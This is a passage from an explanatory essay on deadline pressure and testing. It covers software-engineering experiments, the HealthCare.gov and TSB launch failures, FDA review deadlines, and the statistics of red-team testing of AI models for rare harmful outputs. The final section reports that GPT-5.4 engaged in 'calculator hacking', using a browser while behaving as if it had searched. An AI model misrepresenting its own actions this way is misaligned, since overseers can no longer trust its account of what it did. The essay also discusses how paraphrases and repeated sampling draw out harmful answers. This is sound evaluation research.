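| Second | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Second | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Students with an unrealistic deadline were more honest when such deadlines were common, as Austin predicted. Basten and colleagues concluded that frequent unrealistic deadlines can improve quality. But users are affected by the total number of shortcuts, and in the second experiment the group under the most pressure took the most. Those students were less likely to take a shortcut on any given unrealistic deadline, but they faced many more such deadlines.

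The best evidence for Austin comes from the second half of the first experiment, when pairs in the 90% group almost always chose high quality. By then they had played 24 rounds and had presumably learned that honesty benefited them. Shortcuts did not drop suddenly just above 50%, probably because honesty is risky there unless players trust their partners.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. The main test treated every decision as independent, although each student made many. When the researchers compared pairs instead, they found a clear trend in the second half of the first experiment (p=0.023) but not in the second experiment (p=0.173). They acknowledge making 90% of deadlines unrealistic might be unworkable, and suggest changing the penalties instead.

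### Hurried testers do more per hour and less in total

In Austin's model, developers either finish a task properly or cheat. Testers can also work faster or stop sooner. In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues asked 54 students at Aalto University in Finland to design tests from a specification, which describes what a program should do, and to look for defects in the specification itself. Most students did this twice, once under time pressure and once without, which gave 97 observations. One specification was for a cash machine and the other for an online shop.

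The researchers created pressure by multiplying a student's score by 1.8 for finishing in five minutes, by 1 for 45 minutes and by 0.2 for 85 minutes. The score counted towards a small amount of course credit. Students had no time limit.

Under time pressure, students found 5.9 defects an hour, compared with 4.3 without it, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. Their test design score per hour was 43% higher, a difference of 1.28 standard deviations. In total, they found slightly fewer defects (4.3 compared with 4.8), and their tests were about equally good. The drop in defects was not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of about 0.6 standard deviations.

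Judging by the averages, hurried students stopped after about 44 minutes and the others after a little over an hour. Students who spent longer found more defects, so Mäntylä and colleagues think pressure reduced the total by shortening the search, not by making students worse at it.

Salman and Turhan (2018), in *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked 87 graduate students at the University of Oulu to design tests for a music-playing app, giving some 30 minutes and the others 60. People in a trial run had needed 45 minutes on average. The experimenter reminded the 30-minute group of the time after 15 minutes, then every five minutes.

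The researchers compared each student's tests with a list of 68 possible ones. The hurried students covered 12.1% of the list in the first year of the experiment and 11.4% in the second, while the others covered 13.8% and 14.9%. The difference was statistically significant (p=0.004), although time pressure explained only about 8% of the variation between students.

The two experiments had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In both, time pressure raised output per hour but somewhat reduced the total. Salman and Turhan's hurried students, for example, designed about 18% fewer tests in half the time, or about 1.6 times as many per minute allowed. Mäntylä and colleagues emphasised the higher hourly output, while Salman and Turhan emphasised the lower total.

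Whether the extra speed benefits users depends on what managers do with the time it saves. *More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) reports a manual testing experiment with 130 participants. In their later paper, Mäntylä and colleagues say that time pressure increased the number of defects each person found per hour by 71% but reduced the total each found, though they acknowledge that conditions differed between the groups. Several hurried testers working separately did better than one unhurried tester. A manager could therefore improve testing by giving more people less time each. But if a fixed date cuts the testing period and the team stays the same size, the software gets less testing.

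### What hurried testers leave out

A count of tests or defects doesn't show whether the missing ones were important. Mäntylä and colleagues did not record how serious the defects were, and they warn that their results apply to straightforward tasks in which quantity matters. They would not put time pressure on someone programming an encryption algorithm, for example.

Pressure may also change the kind of tests that people design. Suppose a booking form is specified to accept dates in the next 12 months. A tester can confirm this by entering a date next week, or can try something the specification doesn't cover, such as leaving the form open past midnight. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined an experiment at Oulu with three replications. Participants designed relatively more tests that confirmed the specification, and time pressure made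 this bias significantly stronger. The original experiment alone had not detected the effect of pressure, and the combined results varied between sites, so the effect may be fairly small or depend on the setting.

This result raises the worry that more defects will escape, because tests that follow the specification are the ones developers are most likely to have thought of already. They are also the easiest to automate. Salman and colleagues suggest leaving them to tools, so that people with little time can concentrate on the unexpected cases.

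Testers may not notice that they have done less. In Salman and Turhan's experiment, the hurried students felt much more rushed but did not rate their own performance significantly lower. A manager who asks hurried testers if they are satisfied with their work may therefore get a misleadingly positive answer. Salman and Turhan also report that students who performed better tended to rate themselves lower, but this deserves less weight. They describe the rating scale as running from failure to perfect, whereas Mäntylä and colleagues, who used the same questionnaire, describe it as running from perfect to failure. If the students used the scale in the second direction, those who performed better tended to rate themselves higher.

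### Tight schedules in real projects

Student experiments last an hour or two, but *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) looks at whole projects, using records from 1984 to 1994 at an information technology company with revenue of about $1 billion a year. It measures pressure as the share of the team's estimated time that managers removed. If a team asked for 100 days and got 45, the pressure was 0.55.

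After adjustment for project complexity, product quality and process maturity, the time and work a project took both fell as managers cut the estimate further, then rose. Projects finished soonest when managers cut the estimate by 55%, and took the least work when they cut it by 74%. The U-shaped curve for work was significant under only one of the two statistical methods used.

It would be rash to copy cuts this large. The developers may have expected managers to reduce their estimates and asked for twice the time they needed. A 55% cut would then have left them with a fairly realistic deadline. The sample was also small.

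Nan and colleagues found that pressure had no significant effect on quality, but they measured quality as lines of code per defect found in the final stages of testing. A product scores better on this measure if hurried testers miss more defects, so the result doesn't show whether pressure changed the number of defects that escaped testing.

The U-shaped curve for schedules did not hold up in the later version of the study. Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, used data from an international technology company with $25 billion in annual revenue. Budget pressure had a U-shaped relationship with the time and effort projects took, but schedule pressure had no significant curved effect on either. Nan and Harter suggest that clients' involvement in the projects may have eroded the benefits of schedule pressure. This is possible,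 but they proposed it after the prediction had failed. Mäntylä and colleagues cite the 2009 study as showing that medium *time* pressure gives the highest productivity, but the U-shaped finding was about budgets. The study therefore offers little evidence for an ideal amount of schedule pressure.

### Savings now and repairs later

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) is the widest survey of the evidence, covering 102 papers selected from 5,414 sources. Most of the high-quality studies found that time pressure raised productivity and lowered quality. However, in most of the models that companies use to plan projects, a compressed schedule increases the total amount of work.

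Both could be right, because work that people skip under pressure often has to be done later with more effort. Suppose a developer saves two hours by skipping a code review that had a 20% chance of catching a fault. If the fault would take 15 hours to repair after release, skipping the review adds an average of three hours of repair work. An experiment that ends the same afternoon would record only the two hours saved. The developer's manager may also notice only the saving if someone else makes the repair months later.

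Kuutila and colleagues describe a simulation that Rahmandad and Weiss built from interviews with developers. In the simulation, hurried developers repeatedly work harder but skip reviews, tests and documentation, which leaves them more maintenance to do later. They also stop improving their tools, which slows future work. The simulation explains how pressure could look productive for months and still do more harm than good, though it can't show how common this pattern is.

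### How managers create pressure and react to it

Kuutila and colleagues found that time pressure usually begins with a poor estimate of how long the work will take. Managers can make these estimates worse. At a company studied by Jemielniak, some engineers admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what the managers and the customer wanted to hear. Managers there also took long hours as a sign of commitment. In a company like that, the career penalty in Austin's model is high and the official schedule is a poor guide to when the work will be ready.

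Pressure can affect managers' judgment too. Perlow and colleagues spent 19 months observing an internet start-up that grew from four students to a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. According to Kuutila and colleagues, its managers deliberately created a sense of emergency. Quick decisions helped the company grow at first, but eventually the managers ignored valid objections because they had come to value speed more than good decisions. This was a single company in an unusually frantic industry, but elsewhere too, the people who approve a release may be in as much of a hurry as those who test it.

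In an experiment by Park and colleagues, also covered in the review, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more responsible for doing so. But other research found that testers and developers communicated less when they were short of time. The review also describes evidence from Maruping and colleagues that managers can improve a hurried team's performance by setting interim milestones and changing priorities.

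### Whether regular releases relieve the pressure

Supporters of release trains argue that people feel less pressure when the next release is never far away. Developers of GNOME and Firefox said this from experience, and missing a train does matter less when the wait for the next one is short. In Austin's model, a smaller penalty for lateness makes honesty easier. But a short wait doesn't remove the career penalty if managers mark developers down for every missed train.

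The opposing view is that regular deadlines make the pressure permanent. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development* is about methods that deliver software in short cycles, typically of 20 working days. It calls the urgency created by regular delivery the key to such projects, and argues that teams with very long cycles can be too inactive, but that results can also suffer at the other extreme.

The evidence that short cycles help comes mostly from studies of working methods, reviewed by Kuutila and colleagues. Mann and Maurer found that overtime fell after a team adopted Scrum, a method in which teams plan and complete work in short, fixed periods. Tuomivaara and colleagues found that developers who followed such methods more closely felt less strain by the end of the study, but developers who are less overworked may also find the methods easier to follow. These methods also give teams more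 say in how much work they take on, which could explain the benefit just as well as the shorter cycle.

Mäntylä and colleagues believe that rapid releases can increase time pressure, citing the extra testers and narrower regression testing at Firefox. Linux and Chrome developers still rushed before every cut-off, and rapid-release teams at ING were late more often than slower teams, though by fewer days. Only the studies of working methods looked directly at strain or overtime, and none of this research compared fixed dates with readiness gates at the same cycle length.

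Both sides could be right about different aspects of pressure. Suppose a team works late for the 20 working days before a yearly release. If it switches to releasing every two weeks and works late only on the day before each release, it will have 26 late days a year instead of 20, but never two in a row.

Whether short bursts of pressure or a long crisis is worse probably depends on how well people recover in between. Fujigaki and Mori, also covered in the review, measured stress hormones in engineers. Adrenaline rose before a deadline, while cortisol, which they took as a sign of exhaustion, rose after people had been constantly busy. This suggests that short bursts are easier to bear than a long crisis, provided the team gets a rest afterwards. Staudenmayer and colleagues found that adding spare time during a project let people review their work and change how they were organised. A team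 on a two-week cycle will rarely have such time unless its managers schedule it.

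## Go or no-go decisions when the date is already set

Large projects often end with a go or no-go decision, in which senior people review the test results and either approve the launch or postpone it. This is formally a readiness gate, but if the organisation has already promised a date, the people making the decision also have to answer for missing it. Official inquiries into the American health insurance website HealthCare.gov and the British bank TSB describe how systems that weren't ready passed such gates. Both were single large launches, so unfinished work could not wait for the next scheduled release.

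### HealthCare.gov and a date that people took for law

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required an insurance marketplace in every American state, and the federal government had to run one for any state that didn't build its own. The job went to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the large public insurance programmes, which hired CGI Federal to develop most of the federal marketplace's website. The website opened on October 1, 2013, and failed within hours. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the health department's watchdog, interviewed 86 people and read thousands of documents to find out why.

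The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014, but did not say when the website had to open. CMS had itself moved the opening from July 1 to October 1 while planning the project in 2012. Some staff and contractors still believed that the law set the October date, and others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the whole act. CGI Federal never asked for more time because it assumed that CMS would not go back on the White House's public commitment. There was a precedent for a delay, since CMS had opened an earlier website for Medicare's drug plans three weeks late.

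Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about the project, but few people saw all of them. One consultancy's reports went only to technical staff and another's only to senior officials. In July 2013, a fairly simple early component for creating accounts missed its date, and a week later CMS found 105 defects in it. In August, the agency began cutting features, including the Spanish-language site. A fixed date should lead to such cuts, but the inspector general found that these came too late and were too small to change the outcome.

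Testing was also incomplete because the parts of the system arrived too late for a full end-to-end test of everything an applicant does, from creating an account to choosing a plan. Technical staff told the investigators that launching on time had taken priority over testing, and one official described the launch itself as a test. On September 26, limited tests showed that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. The hosting company doubled the computing capacity within 72 hours, as CMS had asked, and a technical official then told the head of CMS that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

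The formal gate was an authorisation to operate, a document in which a senior official accepts the security risks of a government computer system. CMS's chief information officer usually signed these for one to three years, after security tests were complete. On September 24, the agency's head of information security warned that the main part of the marketplace did not reasonably meet the requirements because of gaps in the testing. Three days later, the head of CMS signed an interim authorisation for six months, on condition that staff monitored the system and finished the tests after launch.

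This replaced a condition for launching with a promise to meet it later. CMS did follow through, doing more security testing in December and issuing a full authorisation on March 12, 2014. But the first enrolment period ended on March 31, so the system ran for nearly all of it without having met the usual condition for launch.

On the first day, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, about five times as many as CMS had expected, and only six managed to choose a plan. The software also made more than 100 database requests for some operations that should have needed one or two, so adding hardware could only partly solve the problem. Late cuts to features may have made things worse. The contractor that built the account system said it had underestimated traffic because it expected many visitors to compare plans without an account, using a tool that CMS had postponed. CMS officials replied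 that the tool would also have required an account. Either way, an end-to-end test should have exposed the misunderstanding.

The fixed date was not the only cause of these problems. The inspector general considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing, and a later date would have given the project more time but not better leadership. The incomplete security tests did not cause the outages. CMS and its contractors got the site working for large numbers of people within two months, and 5.4 million had chosen a plan by the end of the enrolment period. A delay might have spared many of them the problems with the site, although the team learned a lot from watching the live site fail and brought in outside experts only after it had.

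The second enrolment period also had a fixed opening date, November 15, 2014. This time CMS began setting priorities in April and dropped about half of the features its managers had asked for. After October 7, it allowed only code changes that fixed problems found in testing. When a new login system wasn't ready by late summer, the team adapted the old one and launched the new one the following February. In September, it tested a new application form on the smaller number of people who could enrol outside the normal period. The site had no outages, and the median time to log in fell from 18 seconds to 3.

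CMS had other advantages by then, including a working website, clearer leadership and a year's experience, and the comparison can't show how much each of these helped. It still suggests that a readiness gate can work with a fixed date if managers decide early what they can leave out.

### TSB plans backwards from a date

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems, which its contract allowed until 2024. In March 2015, the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB. Sabadell wanted to move TSB to a British version of Sabadell's own platform by the end of 2017 and expected to save about £160 million a year. A Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new system. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which sets out why the regulator fined TSB, no major British bank had attempted a migration of this size and complexity.

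TSB's planners worked "right-to-left", starting from the end date and fitting the work into the time available. A left-to-right plan estimates the work first and derives the date from it. Suppose a system needs 14 months to build and eight to test. A left-to-right plan sets the launch for month 22. If the launch has to come in month 20, a right-to-left plan leaves six months for testing, or four if building takes two months longer than expected.

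TSB's board papers described the plan as "aspirational" in late 2015. TSB nonetheless adopted a plan in March 2016 that set the main migration for November 5, 2017. The Financial Conduct Authority (2022), which also fined TSB, found that the project was already several months behind when TSB adopted this plan. TSB later drew up a left-to-right plan and had another firm review it, but the work kept slipping.

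On September 20, 2017, TSB decided to replan the migration. It acknowledged that the November date had been "deliberately ambitious", "based on very little information" and meant to make people work quickly. Nine days later, the bank announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. The board did not approve the new plan until October 24, so TSB had again announced a date before it knew how much work was left. TSB didn't examine why the old plan had failed when it made the new one, and the project soon fell behind again, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Managing migration and go live risk* (2023).

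The new plan did include a lot of testing and some principles for limiting risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB then departed from these to stay on schedule, without working out how this affected the overall risk. The most important departure concerned the two data centres, which were supposed to share the work at all times so that key services would continue if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. A few weeks before the migration, SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT staff agreed informally. They didn't record the decision or take it to the committee responsible for testing.

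There was a practical reason for the change. According to a review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May, quoted by Tech Monitor, the bank and SABIS ran these tests on equipment that was already supporting live services. The need to protect those services limited the tests they could do. TSB therefore considered the risk of testing both data centres but, according to the regulator, never assessed the risk of not doing so.

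### What TSB's board knew

The decision to migrate went through several formal steps in April 2018:

- On April 5, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were still under way.
- On April 10, the board approved a notice to Lloyds that committed TSB to the migration. This gave up its fallback, a separate copy of Lloyds's systems, which it could otherwise have kept open until March 2019.
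- On the afternoon of April 17, the final report on the tests under heavy use arrived.
- On April 18, the board considered a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead.
- From April 20 to 22, TSB moved its customers' data.

The order matters because the board gave up its fallback a week before the last tests were finished. Nobody could have read the whole memo closely in a day, since it would take more than 32 hours at two minutes a page.

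The evidence was also weaker than it looked. SABIS's letter relied on assurances from its own suppliers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that these were partly statements of what the suppliers intended or expected to do. TSB did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. The regulator later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, who had assured the board that SABIS was ready. According to the Bank of England, the fine was £116,600 before a 30% discount for settling. Some of the reviews by TSB's risk and audit staff had a narrow scope or described the situation only on a particular day, and apparently nobody pointed this out to the board.

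The board did not know about the untested data centre, according to one of its members at the time. In Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019), this person accused SABIS of having "rolled the dice". But TSB's own IT staff had accepted the proposal. They saw it as only a technical matter and did not think they were taking a risk, so the people who could have stopped the launch did not hear about it. The test report mentioned the omission for the digital services, but the shorter memo about the tests did not.

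TSB (2019) defended its board when it published Slaughter and May's review. It disagreed with parts of the review and cited nine successful rehearsals and earlier transitions, a trial with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from managers and suppliers. This defence has some merit, because TSB had already postponed the migration from November to April, and both regulators accept that it never intended to migrate before it was ready.

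The rehearsals were a good guide to whether TSB could transfer the data, and it did transfer every account correctly. But like most of this evidence, they were a poor guide to what mattered, which was whether millions of people could use the new system at once. The 1,600 employees in the trial amounted to about 0.03% of TSB's 5.2 million customers.

TSB could not go back once the data had moved. It had chosen to move most of the data in a single weekend, partly because a gradual migration would have cost more and partly because it believed Lloyds would resist one. Computer Weekly quotes an account of a similar IBM project in which the team ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the problems, then opened the new system first to its own members, other staff and selected customers. A soak time like this would have given TSB a chance to find the faults while they affected few people.

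### The cost to customers and the bank

The new platform began to fail almost immediately. TSB blames coding and capacity problems, as well as inconsistent settings in two data centres that should have been identical. Customers who couldn't get into their accounts online then overwhelmed the branches and telephone lines. The regulator says only that testing both data centres might have revealed some of the wrong settings. That caution seems fair, because a test can miss a fault even when it covers the right equipment.

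Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some of them for several weeks, and criminals exploited the confusion. The failure cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, according to *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). The bank did not fully resolve the problems until December 2018, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to *TSB hit with £48m fine over historic IT fiasco* (Fitzsimons, 2022). The Bank of England announced that the two regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million, reduced from £69.5 million because it settled. Excluding the fines, the failure therefore cost the bank about two years of the savings that Sabadell had hoped for.

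### Deadlines for drug reviewers

Two inquiries into failures can't show how often a deadline leads to a bad decision. The closest thing to a measurement of how deadlines affect safety reviewers comes from medicine. Under an arrangement that began in 1992, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for a promise of faster decisions. By 2008, the agency's goal was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that no law required the agency to meet these deadlines, and that the average review time had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

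The deadline is for a decision, so a reviewer who has doubts about a drug can meet it by refusing approval. The deadline should therefore do no harm if reviewers are as willing to refuse a drug on the last day as on any other.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They looked for serious safety problems after approval, including withdrawals from the market and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that the deadlines had sped up approvals, but that many came right at the deadline, which might have unintended consequences for safety.

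The FDA objected at once. Its staff could not reproduce the figures, and a deputy director said the differences between the two data sets were not small, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That July, Carpenter published a correction and released his raw data with a 151-page memo. He admitted to missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the old and new percentages, which cover approvals from 1993 to 2005.

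The odds ratios in the table are calculated from those rounded percentages. The odds of a problem are the chance that a drug has one divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the two groups were equally risky. The last row is hypothetical.

| Version of the data | Problems among drugs approved near the deadline | Problems among other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
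| Original, March 2008 | 14% | 3% | About 5.3 |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 | About 3.4 |
| Corrected, with four problem drugs moved to the other group | 11% of 84 | 7% of 230 | About 1.7 |

The correction weakened the link but did not eliminate it. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected odds ratio is 1.5 to 8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the link. But the estimate is based on only about 24 drugs with serious problems, 13 in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 really belonged in the other group, the interval would be 0.7 to 4 and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

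Mistakes of that kind are quite possible, because the two sides did not seem to agree on which drugs were approved close to the deadline. The FDA's deputy director said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before it. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28% did. The two sides may have counted different drugs or defined "just before" differently, but the whole comparison depends on which approvals count as close to the deadline.

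Part of the link could also arise because some drugs are harder to evaluate. If the evidence about a drug is hard to interpret, reviewers will probably take longer and finish near the deadline, and the drug may also be more likely to cause trouble later. A better test would compare drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it, since their reviews were of similar length. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the later group should cause no less trouble. The percentages above don't allow this comparison because they group all the other drugs together.

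In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that time limits on reviews were associated with more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis had left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding plausible controls, they found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Neither side was neutral, since Carpenter was defending his own work and Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study. Because there were so few serious problems to count, the statistically insignificant result is compatible with a real effect of moderate size.

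The finding still gives reason to suspect that review deadlines can harm safety, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much. Even if the effect is real, the deadlines might be worthwhile because they also bring useful drugs to patients sooner.

### How the burden of proof moves

HealthCare.gov and TSB reached their launches in much the same way. The organisation announced a date before anyone knew how long the work would take. Building the system took longer than planned, which left less time for testing. By the final review, the date had become the standard by which people judged the evidence, and they asked whether the problems they knew about were bad enough to justify a delay. (Critics later said much the same about OpenAI's launch of its GPT-4o model in 2024.)

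Under a readiness gate, the people who want to launch are supposed to prove that the system works, but in these two cases anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that it would fail. One health department official described the new rule this way: "In the absence of major problems, it was important to move forward."

A team can launch only when every test has passed, or launch unless a test has failed. These two rules lead to the same decision when every test is complete, but they can differ when some are missing. Suppose a launch requires ten tests, of which seven have passed and three have not been run. The first rule delays the launch, while the second allows it. Under the second rule, a team that is short of time improves its chances of approval by running fewer tests.

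A missing test also leaves more risk than people may realise. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of a serious fault, and a test would catch that fault four times in five. If the system passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 8%. If nobody runs the test, the chance is still 30%, but a manager who sees no failures on the list may treat the system as if it had passed.

People have reasons to let the burden shift. A delay is certain, and everyone can see who asked for it. Harm from launching too early is only possible, and many people would share the blame for it. As in Austin's model of developers' shortcuts, nobody wants to be the only one to admit being late. CGI Federal expected a refusal, so it did not ask for more time, and CMS's leaders could take its silence as a sign that the project was on track.

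In the drug reviews, by contrast, the company still has to show that its drug is safe and effective, however close the deadline is. If Carpenter is right, a deadline can affect safety decisions even when the burden of proof has not formally shifted.

A written gate can partly guard against the shift if its rules treat a missing test as a failed one and specify who may make an exception. Debian, for example, lets only a release manager authorise a release with a known critical bug. CMS's interim authorisation met part of this standard, because a named official signed it and it listed the remaining work. TSB's decision about its data centres met none of it, because the people who dropped the test did not think they were making an exception.

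These cases are a biased sample. Investigators wrote about HealthCare.gov and TSB because those projects failed, and researchers could study drug reviews because the FDA keeps records of its approvals and safety warnings. Anyone who looks back at a failed project will find ignored warnings, but successful projects have them too. CMS staff had seen other big launches with tight deadlines and last-minute problems, and one official recalled a sense that "it is always like this on major projects".

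Suppose that one large launch in ten fails badly, and that managers cut testing short in 80% of the failures and 50% of the successes. Then about 15% of launches with shortened testing would fail, compared with 4% of the others. That difference would be a strong reason not to cut testing. But about 85% of the managers who did it would have successful launches, and they might well conclude from experience that cutting testing was safe.

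## What a testing period of fixed length can detect

At HealthCare.gov and TSB, managers dropped tests to meet deadlines. But a team that runs every planned test can still miss a serious but rare failure, and people use AI models so much that even rare failures happen often.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer to a proportion p of prompts, and testers try n prompts chosen independently. The chance that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

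1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model fails on 1 in 100,000 prompts and testers try 10,000, they have about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure. If the public then sends the model 10 million prompts a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Testers would need to try about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n after n trials. After 10,000 answers without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses.

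Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to public safety tests. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest Kaur looked at has 2,100. The table gives the chance that a test finds nothing.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
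| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Small tests are quite informative about common failures but much less so about rare ones. If someone thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, 520 answers without a failure should reduce their probability for the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces it only to about 44%.

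Kaur also calculates how many clean answers a developer should want before launching. Suppose that launching an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the two possible failure rates again start out equally likely. The developer then needs 915 clean answers to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 to tell 0.01% from 0.005%. The right amount of testing depends on how rare and how bad the failure is, but a testing period of fixed length doesn't change with either.

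Extra computers can replace extra days of testing only if the trials are independent, they resemble real use, and no part of the work has to happen in sequence. Under those conditions, ten machines produce as many answers in one day as one machine does in ten.

### When prompts repeat each other

Test writers often produce many prompts by varying a few templates. A model tends to answer the variants alike, so each extra one adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts made from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

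The size of this effect varies a lot between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in a score, with and without a correction for related questions. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. On another, the ratio was only 1.1.

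Asking a model the same question again can still be useful, because its answers are partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always produced the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

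Small changes in wording mattered even more. The researchers estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, less than once in a million tries. They estimated that it would do so 19% of the time for the worst of 25 paraphrases. A test that uses one wording and one answer per request can therefore be badly misleading about that request.

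If an expert attacker tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts this as one trial, not 100. That one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose an expert would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed attack would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts would be for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To know the 90% figure, the developer has to try the same attack on a model that definitely has the dangerous ability, and Kaur found that developers almost never report doing so.

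### When the test differs from real use

If a model fails only in Welsh and no tester writes in Welsh, a million test answers without a failure give no upper bound on how often it fails Welsh speakers. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The tests therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they might still represent what attackers do, as their designers intended.

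OpenAI has tried testing new models on real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with its behavior after launch. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

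OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

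The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real software. Simulating more conversations would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected that error.

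After the launch, they also searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Under the 3/n bound, a search of that size could rule out anything more common than about 1 in 230,000. They claimed to rule out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that their automated audit might overlook a behaviour that appeared fewer than ten times and allowed for missing any of up to ten new types. A simulation of a million conversations has a 9.5% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10 million, the same chance of success as the test in the first example.

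### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers would need 3 billion prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate such probabilities from much smaller tests.

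Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. They can calculate the probability of a particular answer without waiting for the model to give it, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The riskiest prompt in a large set usually has a higher probability of producing a harmful answer than the riskiest in a small one. They found that this probability rises in a regular way, with its logarithm shrinking toward zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

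Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10^−4). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60. Someone who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

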